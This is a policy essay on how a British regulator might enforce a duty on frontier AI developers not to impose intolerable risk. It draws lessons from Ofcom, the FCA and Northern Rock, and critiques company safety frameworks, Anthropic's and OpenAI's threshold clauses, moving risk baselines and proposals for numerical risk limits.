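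The operator also does most of the analysis. It chooses the scenarios and estimates the probabilities, and it has an obvious interest in the result. Goodfellow's slides warn the pipeline industry against "cherry-picking" when it uses risk estimates to justify departures from the normal code. HSE replies that it usually requires a sensitivity analysis before it accepts that a precaution costs too much, that it can reject a safety case, and that a court has the final say. These checks work tolerably well for pipelines because HSE employs pipeline specialists and there is a code against which to judge departures. An AI regulator would start with neither, and might have to take much of the developer's analysis on trust for its first few years unless AISI were allowed to share its test results with it.

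## How British regulators gave content to two other broad duties

HSE could rely on decades of established good practice, which a regulator of frontier AI would not have. Two other British regulators had to work out what a broad duty meant with much less existing guidance. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 against social networks, pornography sites and other online services. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and its predecessor have supervised banks and insurers under a page of general principles since 2001. The two systems differ on whether a company that follows the detailed requirements has fully met the duty, a question the 2025 AI proposal leaves open.

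### From a duty of care to a code

The Online Safety Act began as an idea at Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation. From 2018 William Perrin, one of its trustees, and Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, proposed that online companies should owe a statutory duty of care, modelled on the 1974 Act. Under their proposal, a regulator would examine a company's systems and processes instead of ruling on individual posts. Carnegie UK (2023) reported that the government had adopted the proposal "in part" and recommended the same approach for AI.

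Carnegie UK also revived a test that a government group on risk assessment published in 2002 for risks that nobody can measure. Under this test, regulators should take precautions when there is good reason to believe that harm may occur and the risk is too uncertain to assess with confidence. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Like HSE's procedure for uncertain events, though, the test helps more in justifying safeguards than in deciding when to stop an activity.

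Ministers proposed a new online regulator in 2019 but later gave the job to Ofcom, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Section 10 requires services to take "proportionate measures" to mitigate and manage the risk that people will use them to commit certain serious offences. This duty is nearly as open-ended as a duty not to impose intolerable risks, but it became something a company could follow in four steps.

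1. Ofcom published a register of risks, which sets out the evidence on how each kind of harm happens and which features of a service, such as livestreaming or anonymous accounts, make it more likely.
2. Each company assesses its own service against that evidence. The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", and the company must update it before any significant change to the service.
3. Ofcom drafts codes of practice, which recommend measures according to a service's size and risks. Parliament can reject a code before it takes effect.
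4. The company adopts the recommended measures, or uses others and records how they meet the duty.

For example, Ofcom's register identifies file-sharing as a common way to distribute images of child sexual abuse. If a file-sharing site's own assessment puts it at high risk, the code recommends hash-matching, software that compares each upload with a database of known illegal images. Several file-sharing services adopted technology of this kind after an Ofcom enforcement programme, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025). The four steps turn a general duty about crime into a question that an investigator can answer quickly, namely whether the site runs the software.

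### Following the code as a defence

Section 49 of the Act gives companies a strong reason to follow a code. If a company adopts the measures recommended for a duty, the law treats it as complying with that duty. A company that departs from the code does not automatically break the law, but has to defend its own approach. (The 1974 Act leans the other way. Departing from an approved code counts against a defendant, and following one carries no statutory immunity.)

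If a platform's risk assessment finds a serious danger that no measure in the code addresses, the platform can adopt everything in the code, leave the danger alone and still count as compliant. Critics, including the Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group that Woods advises, argue that the codes have in this way turned a duty about outcomes into a checklist. They also object to how Ofcom chooses measures. Ofcom wants evidence that a measure works before recommending it, and that evidence mostly exists for measures that some company already uses.

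Ofcom's answer is partly legal. Schedule 4 of the Act requires the measures in a code to be proportionate, technically feasible, and clear and detailed enough for companies to understand what they involve in practice. A measure such as "deal with every risk you find" would be unlikely to meet those requirements. Ofcom also describes its first codes as a foundation to build on, and it has been adding measures since. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* reports that Ofcom announced more on 16 November, including wider use of hash-matching and a requirement to ban users who share child abuse material. Those should take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves.

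Ofcom had consulted on many of these changes in June 2025, so the revision will have taken about a year and a half. That is slow compared with the growth of the problem. Childlight, a research institute in Edinburgh, found that reports involving AI-generated abuse material rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, though its data director cautions that better detection and reporting might explain some of the increase.

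Ofcom is right that companies need to know what to do, but that doesn't explain why the protection has to be complete. For frontier AI, Parliament could let a code protect a developer only against the risks it addresses and leave the general duty in force for all others, especially dangers that the developer's own tests have found. If following the code gave complete protection, developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a short one.

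The defence is already limited to the duties to reduce risk and does not cover the separate duty to assess it. On 6 October 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instants, an Instagram feature with disappearing content, before launching it in May. Meta replied that it had conducted a risk analysis and briefed Ofcom several times before the launch, according to LBC's *Ofcom opens investigation into Meta over potential failure to comply*. The investigation may be the closest parallel in British law to an inquiry into whether an AI developer examined a model properly before release. Ofcom will have to decide how thorough an assessment must be when the company had ample opportunity to do it well but a commercial reason to finish quickly.

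### Thirty-one fines, two payers

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 13 October 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, £20,000, to 4chan, an American message board that had ignored two requests for information (Ofcom, *Online safety industry bulletin*, 2025). In February 2026 it fined 8579 LLC £1.35 million for failing to check users' ages, the largest penalty in the campaign on pornography. Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, interprets these decisions as a move from overseeing compliance programmes to sustained enforcement.

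Ofcom had collected less than 2% of its online safety fines when its online safety director wrote to a House of Lords committee in 2026. The letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), reports 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000. Most of the early targets were small services based overseas, and some had structured themselves to avoid enforcement. Later in 2026 Ofcom fined four more pornography providers £875,000, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*.

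Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October that what companies did after being fined was a better test than whether they paid. LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* reports her figures. Of the nine providers with unpaid fines, two had introduced effective age checks, four had blocked British users, and three were still available with the risks unaddressed. She also said that Ofcom had launched 41 investigations and closed more than half. Her defence is fair for pornography, because a site that blocks British users no longer exposes children in Britain to it. It would be weak for an AI model that helped someone abroad to start a pandemic, because the pandemic would reach Britain even if the model were blocked there.

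The letter to the Lords also describes the limits of Ofcom's powers. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a service's income or block access to it in Britain, but generally only while the breach continues, and not just because a company hasn't paid a fine. Even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggests that the committee consider a new power for Ofcom to require urgent action itself, with safeguards. An AI regulator would need a similar power from the start, because an emergency involving a frontier model may well be over before a court can rule.

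Nearly all the penalties described so far were for breaching fairly specific requirements to check ages or answer a letter. Ofcom has much less experience proving that a company managed a risk badly.

### Principles in finance

Financial firms have been subject to broad duties for longer. In December 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, brought into force eleven Principles for Businesses. For example, a firm must act with integrity, treat its customers fairly and tell the regulator anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. The FSA could fine a firm for breaching a principle even if the firm had broken no detailed rule. The FSA also had thousands of pages of these rules, and before the financial crisis it wanted to cut them back and rely more on the principles. According to the FSA's own Turner Review in 2009, the official philosophy was that markets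 largely corrected themselves and that senior managers were better placed than regulators to judge a firm's risks.

Then Northern Rock failed, having financed its mortgages mainly by borrowing from the markets. In September 2007, after those markets froze, savers queued to withdraw their money. The FSA's internal auditors reported in March 2008 that supervisors had not followed up weaknesses in the bank's business model, managers had not properly reviewed the supervisors' work, and the FSA had assigned too few people to the bank. A year later the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". He promised that supervisors would question firms' decisions before those decisions went wrong.

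The principles alone do not explain the bank failures. Banks also failed in the United States, which relied more on detailed rules, and the international rules on bank capital and liquidity were too weak. The auditors described a regulator that had left firms to judge risk and then hardly checked their judgements.

The principles mattered a great deal in a later dispute over payment protection insurance. Banks had sold millions of these policies, which were meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Many customers could never have claimed, and some didn't know they had bought a policy. In 2010 the FSA told firms to judge complaints about past sales against the principles as well as the detailed sales rules. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in court. It argued that a firm which followed the FSA's specific rules for these sales had done its duty,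 and that the FSA couldn't use general principles to add obligations afterwards. The FSA's rulebook also prevented customers from suing over a breach of principle, and the banks thought that making them compensate customers for such breaches got around this restriction.

Mr Justice Ouseley rejected the challenge in April 2011. He called the principles the "ever present substrata" beneath the specific rules, which apply the principles to particular situations but don't exhaust them. Customers still could not sue a firm for breaching a principle. But the FSA could require firms to take the principles into account when handling complaints, and the Financial Ombudsman could take them into account when deciding what was fair and reasonable in a dispute. Firms paid out about £38 billion between 2011 and 2019.

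A bank that follows the rulebook may still have breached a principle, whereas a platform that follows Ofcom's code has met its duty under the Online Safety Act. The banks had some reason to complain about hindsight, and an AI developer would make the same complaint. But the complaint is weaker coming from a developer that knows of a serious danger and says nothing because no rule mentions it.

### The Consumer Duty

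In July 2023 the FCA added a twelfth principle, which requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must also follow three general rules under it: act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA describes the outcomes it wants in four areas, including whether the price is fair for what the customer gets. Firms must monitor the results and be able to show them to the FCA, and their boards must review them every year. The duty therefore makes firms produce the evidence that a supervisor can use to judge them.

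The clearest sign that the duty had an effect is in GAP insurance, which covers the difference between what a driver paid for a car and what an ordinary insurer pays out if the car is written off. The FCA found that only 6% of premiums went on claims, while some insurers paid as much as 70% in commission to the businesses that sold the policies. In February 2024, seven months after the duty took effect, the FCA announced that firms with about 80% of the market had agreed to stop selling GAP insurance while they dealt with its concerns. It got this agreement without imposing a fine or making a new rule about the product.

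It is much harder to tell whether the duty has made customers better off overall, because interest rates and the cost of living changed a good deal over the same period and there is no group of British customers without the duty to compare with. The costs are a little clearer, since the FCA estimated before the duty started that firms would spend about £0.7 billion to £2.4 billion preparing for it.

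### When to use principles and when to use rules

The Centre for the Governance of AI had considered this choice a year before its 2025 proposal, in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum and argues that each requirement needs its own place on it. Its first question is how specific a requirement can be. A detailed rule makes sense if people understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it, and if companies badly need certainty. Its second question is who should write the detail, which depends on who has the expertise, who can update it quickly and whose interests match the public's.

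For frontier AI in 2024, the answers mostly favored principles. In testing, for example, a model may show a dangerous ability only when given the right instructions, software tools or further training, and the best method differs between models. The developer usually knows most about its own model, so a fixed test written by an official could miss the ability. By contrast, Schuett and colleagues thought lawmakers could already write rules about what kinds of information developers must report. They expected the whole system to become more rule-based as good practice emerged.

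Their model principle is that developers must reduce risks "to an acceptable level", which is close to the later duty on intolerable risk. They endorse it provided that regulators have access to information and the power to correct a company's practices, outside experts check the developer's claims, and the government urgently builds up the regulator's expertise. They even suggest stationing some officials permanently in developers' offices.

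The argument also depends on several assumptions, and its proponents accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if these are wrong. One assumption is that developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are large and few. A more important one is that a regulator can judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate even when it couldn't have designed them. The proponents also acknowledge that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. This could support either approach, because a company may abuse the freedom that a principle gives it or look for loopholes in a rule.

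### How the argument fares against the two cases

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, its first safety duties took effect in March 2025 and the first fine followed in October 2025. Ofcom needed about 17 months to bring the first duties into force, although it was an established regulator and had been preparing for years. If Parliament passed a frontier AI law at the end of 2027 and the regulator worked at the same pace, the duties would start in spring 2029 and the first fine would come around the end of 2029. Developers would have released several generations of models by then. The FCA moved much faster on GAP insurance because it already had supervisors, rule-making powers and a relationship with every firm in the market.

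A principle should be quicker to bring into force than a code, which is a point in favour of Schuett and colleagues. The duties Ofcom enforces had to wait for its guidance and codes. Parliament could bring the AI duty into force at once, together with a few plain rules on answering the regulator's questions and reporting serious incidents, and add the code later. The early fines on 4chan suggest such rules are the easiest to enforce.

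Ofcom oversees more than 100,000 companies, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*. Its several hundred online safety staff cannot study each company closely, so it needs a code that companies can apply to themselves. A frontier regulator would have perhaps ten developers to watch. It could assign a team to each developer and argue with it about its particular models, which is the kind of supervision a principle requires.

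Northern Rock's failure casts doubt on the assumption that judging safeguards is easier than designing them. The FSA had more than 2,000 staff and wide powers, and the bank's dependence on market borrowing was well known. Supervisors didn't have to invent a better way to run a bank, but they still failed to press a successful company, during a boom, about the danger of its strategy. An AI regulator could hire excellent scientists and fail in the same way. Officials stationed inside a laboratory would learn more about its models but might also come to share its staff's optimism, a risk that Schuett and colleagues acknowledge in discussing industry capture.

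Ofcom's system provides good legal certainty. The law firm Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* found that even the size of the first four fines followed Ofcom's published guidance. The banks had far less certainty and paid £38 billion, but they survived, which supports the view that large firms can operate under a broad principle. Most frontier developers have the lawyers and the money to do the same.

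Neither case supports imprisoning people for breaching the general duty. Firms that breach the FCA's principles can face fines, orders to pay compensation and restrictions on their business. The Online Safety Act can make senior managers criminally liable, but only for specific failures such as not complying with a request for information. A frontier AI law could make the same division, with civil penalties for judging a risk badly and criminal penalties for hiding test results or defying an order to stop. The order would specify exactly what the company had to do, so a court could convict without deciding for itself how much risk is intolerable.

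## Company thresholds since the Seoul commitments of 2024

Ofcom and the FCA wrote most of the detail behind their broad duties, but in frontier AI the companies wrote it first. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which brought the word "intolerable" into AI policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu.ai in China.

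### The promises and what became of them

Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating when severe risks, unless adequately reduced, would be "deemed intolerable". If it could not keep the risks below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's announcement. The companies would take advice from their home governments "as appropriate" and publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, makes clear that each company would decide for itself what it found intolerable.

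Most of the leading developers published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that four more companies joined the commitments and that 12 companies had published policies by December 2025. IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai signed in Seoul but were not among the 12.

Companies did worse at keeping their promise to define intolerable risk. Nine of the 12 policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. But these thresholds don't limit how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place, which the definition of intolerable risk was supposed to do.

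METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine company policies and for halting development in eight. Its count included the policy Anthropic had at the time, but two months later the company replaced it with one that makes most of its promises to delay depend on what competitors do.

On the second day of the summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a parallel pledge to agree on the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without safeguards (Computer Weekly, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*). China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement (MLex, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*, 2024). The OECD then ran an expert survey and a public consultation, which it discusses in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The French summit ended without an agreed threshold. In November 2026, MPs in Britain, which had co-hosted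 the Seoul summit, still listed risk thresholds as missing.

### Five frameworks compared

The table below gives the highest thresholds in five frameworks. Anthropic's come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, and OpenAI's from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. By August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The other three frameworks are the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

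| Company | Biological | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for novel weapons | None | Can replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress" |
| OpenAI | Helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Fully automates AI research |
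| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources cause added "expected harm at severe scale" | Gives enough help with major attacks to add harm on that scale | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| Meta | "High-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities" | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | None |
| Amazon | Enables a non-expert to make and use a weapon reliably | Enables a moderately skilled attacker to find and exploit valuable new flaws | Fully automates the development of frontier models |

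None of the five gives a probability. Google DeepMind comes closest by using the term "expected harm", which is from probability theory, but it attaches no number to it. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a start-up, rely heavily on benchmark scores. These scores measure how a model does on a test, and nobody knows how to convert them into an annual chance of a pandemic.

The harms also differ more than the table shows. Anthropic's biological threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, while Amazon's concerns an amateur. A model could cross one threshold and still be far from the other.

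All five companies judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the staff's conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. At Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, senior managers or internal committees decide.

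Anthropic lets others see more of its reasoning than the other developers do. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and shows the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. It must obtain an outside review if the report covers a model above its AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewer may publish criticism but can't block the company's decisions.

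Crossing a threshold mostly obliges the company to add safeguards. OpenAI says it will not release a model above its "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Above "Critical", its top level, it also requires safeguards during development. Amazon promises safeguards and, according to METR, has a condition for halting deployment but none for halting development. Meta has the strictest wording, saying it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and it cannot reduce the risk.

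Even the top thresholds fall far short of a ban. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after its own *Path to Astra* had placed the model above the Critical cyber threshold. The judgement about what society must not bear depends on the meaning of the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the lab-monitoring blog AI Lab Watch, called the new version clearly better than the old one, but objected that it mostly did not say how confident the company must be that its safeguards work, and so was not much of a commitment.

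### Anthropic's rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic had something close to an intolerable-risk rule. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) stated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". A footnote allowed one exception. If another frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its requirements, because the risk Anthropic added would be small.

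The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry make it unlikely that even well-funded attackers could reliably get round the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

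Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor can end this obligation by catching up. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own measures match theirs.

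Anthropic's policy defines "highly capable" as being above the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only the biological threshold would trigger neither promise to delay, even if Anthropic were years ahead. The company does say it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover.

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave when it announced the change was that the old thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

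Second, governments had not acted. Anthropic had hoped that a company reaching a threshold would persuade others that the danger was real, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to put in place the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

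In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

### The case against the rewrite

The competition argument has some merit, but every developer can believe at once that it is the responsible one and that its own pause would give the lead to somebody worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy behind the argument, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top" and which involves being a leading developer, adopting good practices and letting market pressure spread them. He argues that Anthropic's racing also encourages others to race, and that the company could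 set a good example from second place. If even the industry's best practices are inadequate, as he thinks, spreading them does little to make up for speeding everyone up.

A regulator could follow HSE's rule for railway operators. Competition could still be considered, but companies with a financial stake would no longer decide how much it should matter.

The timing also deserves criticism. In a note of 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its latest model had not crossed the AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, saying openly that it wanted to do so before it reached the higher levels. Ziosi and colleagues describe ordinary risk management as setting criteria first and then measuring the risk against them. Revising the criteria as the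 risk approaches is sometimes unavoidable with a new technology, but a regulator would have to justify letting a chemical company do it.

A less noticed change in Anthropic's new policy may matter more for the law. Risk Reports must explain whether Anthropic believes the risks it has identified are "justified by corresponding benefits". Under an intolerable-risk standard, no benefit can justify a risk above a set threshold. The new policy has no such threshold and leaves Anthropic, which earns the revenue, to weigh the risks against the benefits.

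In Anthropic's favour, the rewrite is candid. It commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. The company has also held back when no clause required it to. In late November it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

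The delay is evidence that the present management will accept some losses, but it is weak evidence about the policy, because chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no particular safety risk had caused it. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, so it will have to justify future delays to a much larger group of shareholders. Amodei no longer wants the public to depend on goodwill, and is asking for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations.

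### OpenAI's clause

In April 2025, six months after Anthropic's footnote first appeared, OpenAI said it might "adjust" its safety requirements if another laboratory released a high-risk system without similar protections. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked this policy change to commercial pressure to release models quickly.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set conditions for adjusting its requirements. The company would first confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

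The announcement is a good condition because outsiders can tell whether OpenAI has met it. The check on overall risk is much weaker. Once a careless competitor has released a dangerous model, a second one adds little risk, so the condition is easiest to meet just when it is needed. One reckless release anywhere in the world could therefore lead a company to loosen safeguards that it was able to keep.

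OpenAI has recently been stricter than the clause requires. It says that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that it now requires safety cases. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI described the pause as costly and said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

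OpenAI proposes shared capability limits. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit, so that careful developers would not lose out. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A legal limit would need a better measure, because laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist admits, according to InfoCom.

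### How small additions become a large risk

Both companies' clauses rest on marginal risk, so a great deal depends on the baseline.

Some thresholds use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's lower biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons with the best models of 2023. Other baselines change as new models and tools are released. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which becomes harder to show as similar models reach the market. Amazon asks what a model adds to other publicly available research and tools.

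This example, with invented figures, shows why a moving baseline is dangerous. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.01% a year, and the industry releases one new frontier model a month. A developer may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth, and every model raises it by the full tenth. After *n* releases, the annual risk is 0.01% × 1.1ⁿ.

| Time | Releases so far | Annual risk |
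|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 year | 12 | 0.031% |
| 2 years | 24 | 0.098% |
| 3 years | 36 | 0.31% |
| 4 years | 48 | 0.97% |

After four years, the risk is nearly 1 in 100, about 97 times its starting level, and nobody has broken the rule. The 48th release alone adds about 0.09 percentage points, almost nine times the entire starting risk, but its developer can truthfully call this a 10% increase.

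If the rule had instead capped the total at twice the starting risk, the first seven releases would have been permitted, bringing the total to 0.0195%. The eighth would have exceeded the limit, so its developer would have had to improve its safeguards or wait.

The example assumes that the old models stay available and that society's defences don't improve. Better vaccines or stricter checks on DNA orders would slow the growth, and a safer model might draw users away from a worse one. But a rule based on a moving baseline has no ceiling, so it depends entirely on such improvements arriving in time.

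Simultaneous releases are a problem even without a long series. If two companies launch equally dangerous models in the same week, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing because the other would still be available. Each model's marginal risk is then close to zero, even though the two together create all of the new danger.

Even with fixed baselines, OpenAI and Anthropic can bring back a moving one at a later stage. Anthropic measures novel-weapons ability against a 2023 baseline, but may then decide to go ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar risks. However, if that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's policy requires approval of the Risk Report by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. The company must in that case also explain how it compared itself with its competitors and what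 it did to encourage regulation.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because a ban protects very few people if anyone can already download a similar model for free. That fact should not affect whether a risk counts as intolerable, but the regulator should be able to consider it when choosing a remedy. A regulator can see every developer's test results and act against the worst model first, whereas a company knows little about its rivals' results and tends to guess in its own favor.

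### Could the law adopt these thresholds?

A regulator couldn't simply copy the companies' thresholds into law as the meaning of "intolerable". If it treated OpenAI's Critical level as the line, it would ban models that might be acceptable with good safeguards. If it drew the line where safeguards fail to minimise risk "sufficiently", it would define "intolerable" with another vague word. And if the law referred to each company's latest framework, a company could change its legal duty by editing that framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

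The thresholds would be more useful as triggers, and the biological ones are the best candidates. Several companies worry about models that help people with basic training make a known biological weapon or help experts make a new one. A regulator could write a common version of both thresholds, fix the baseline year, and remove any exception based on what competitors have done. A developer whose model crossed either threshold would have to present a safety case before going further.

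A cyber threshold would take more work, since Anthropic's policy contains none. A threshold for AI research is not ready. Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, AI could do most of the work of improving AI without crossing the threshold for speed, as long as overall progress was no faster than before.

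The law would also have to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's biological tests were. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A regulator could require every developer to do the same by treating a threshold as crossed until the developer shows otherwise. The burden of proof would then fall on the party with the evidence, as it does under section 40 of the 1974 Act.

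If the developer failed to make a convincing case, the regulator could treat the risk as intolerable without estimating a probability. Anthropic already recommends a roughly similar approach for the industry. It wants each developer to present a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, and it says third parties should probably decide which arguments are good enough.

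## Research proposals for deciding what is intolerable

The companies' frameworks don't set a maximum probability of catastrophe above which the developer must stop. Some researchers propose setting one, while others propose a list of abilities that no model may have without safeguards. Choosing that list well also requires deciding how likely a catastrophe may be.

### A limit with a number in it

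Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made the case for a number a month after the Seoul summit. (Anderljung later co-wrote the 2025 proposal for a duty.) If *N* is the size of a harm, such as a number of deaths, and *F(N)* is the highest probability allowed for it, an activity stays within their risk threshold when:

probability of a harm of size *N* or more, over a set period ≤ *F(N)*

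A regulator can set a maximum probability for one level of harm or for several. Several limits form a falling line on a graph, because regulators allow large accidents less often than small ones. American aviation guidance sets a single limit, under which a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour.

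The formula is of little use until someone settles what counts as harm from the activity. A limit on one kind of accident should be stricter than a limit on all kinds together. The American regulator of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Someone must also choose the period over which harm is counted. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business calendar, but admit that this would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build. A law could avoid the problem by counting any attack that the model helped to start during the year, whenever the deaths occur.

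They would probably count harm anywhere in the world, and at minimum harm that would not have happened without the model. They also suggest that the duty might cover only direct effects, which would include an attack by a criminal user but exclude job losses. These choices largely settle which harm the duty covers, before anyone has picked a probability.

### Working back to a model's abilities

Most industries compare estimated risk directly with a risk limit. For AI, Koessler and colleagues mainly want companies to use the limit indirectly, to decide which model abilities should trigger safeguards.

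1. Set the risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the paths to the harm. In one path, a terrorist group has the idea for a weapon, develops it with a model's help and releases it.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Test each new model for that ability, and require the safeguards once a model has it.

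American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to decide what equipment every plant must have. This approach helps with AI because testing an ability is much easier than estimating a risk. Companies already follow parts of the procedure, but in 2024 they mostly considered whether an ability could lead to disaster and left out how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict as well as too lax, since an ability does little harm if the people who would misuse it can't access the model.

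A limit set in advance also stops a company from deciding, once it has a finished model and a launch date, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. The limit expresses the risks of different dangers in the same units. Without common units, a company could easily guard against cyberattacks ten times more strictly than against pandemics and never notice. The company can still choose its safeguards, so it has a reason to look for cheaper and better ones.

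The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and developers know what their models can do while governments know more about the people who might misuse them. A company that can't change a fixed limit may also be tempted to adjust its risk estimate to stay within it. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that one might estimate the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it. That would make it harder for any one person to skew the overall estimate, though the company would still choose the assessors unless a regulator did.

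Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to be responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that criminal and negligence law already deal with remote consequences, and that a regulator could confine the limit to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other business can be held responsible. Setting a limit also requires deciding what a life is worth and how much to care about future generations. Companies already make those decisions, without writing them down, whenever they release a model.

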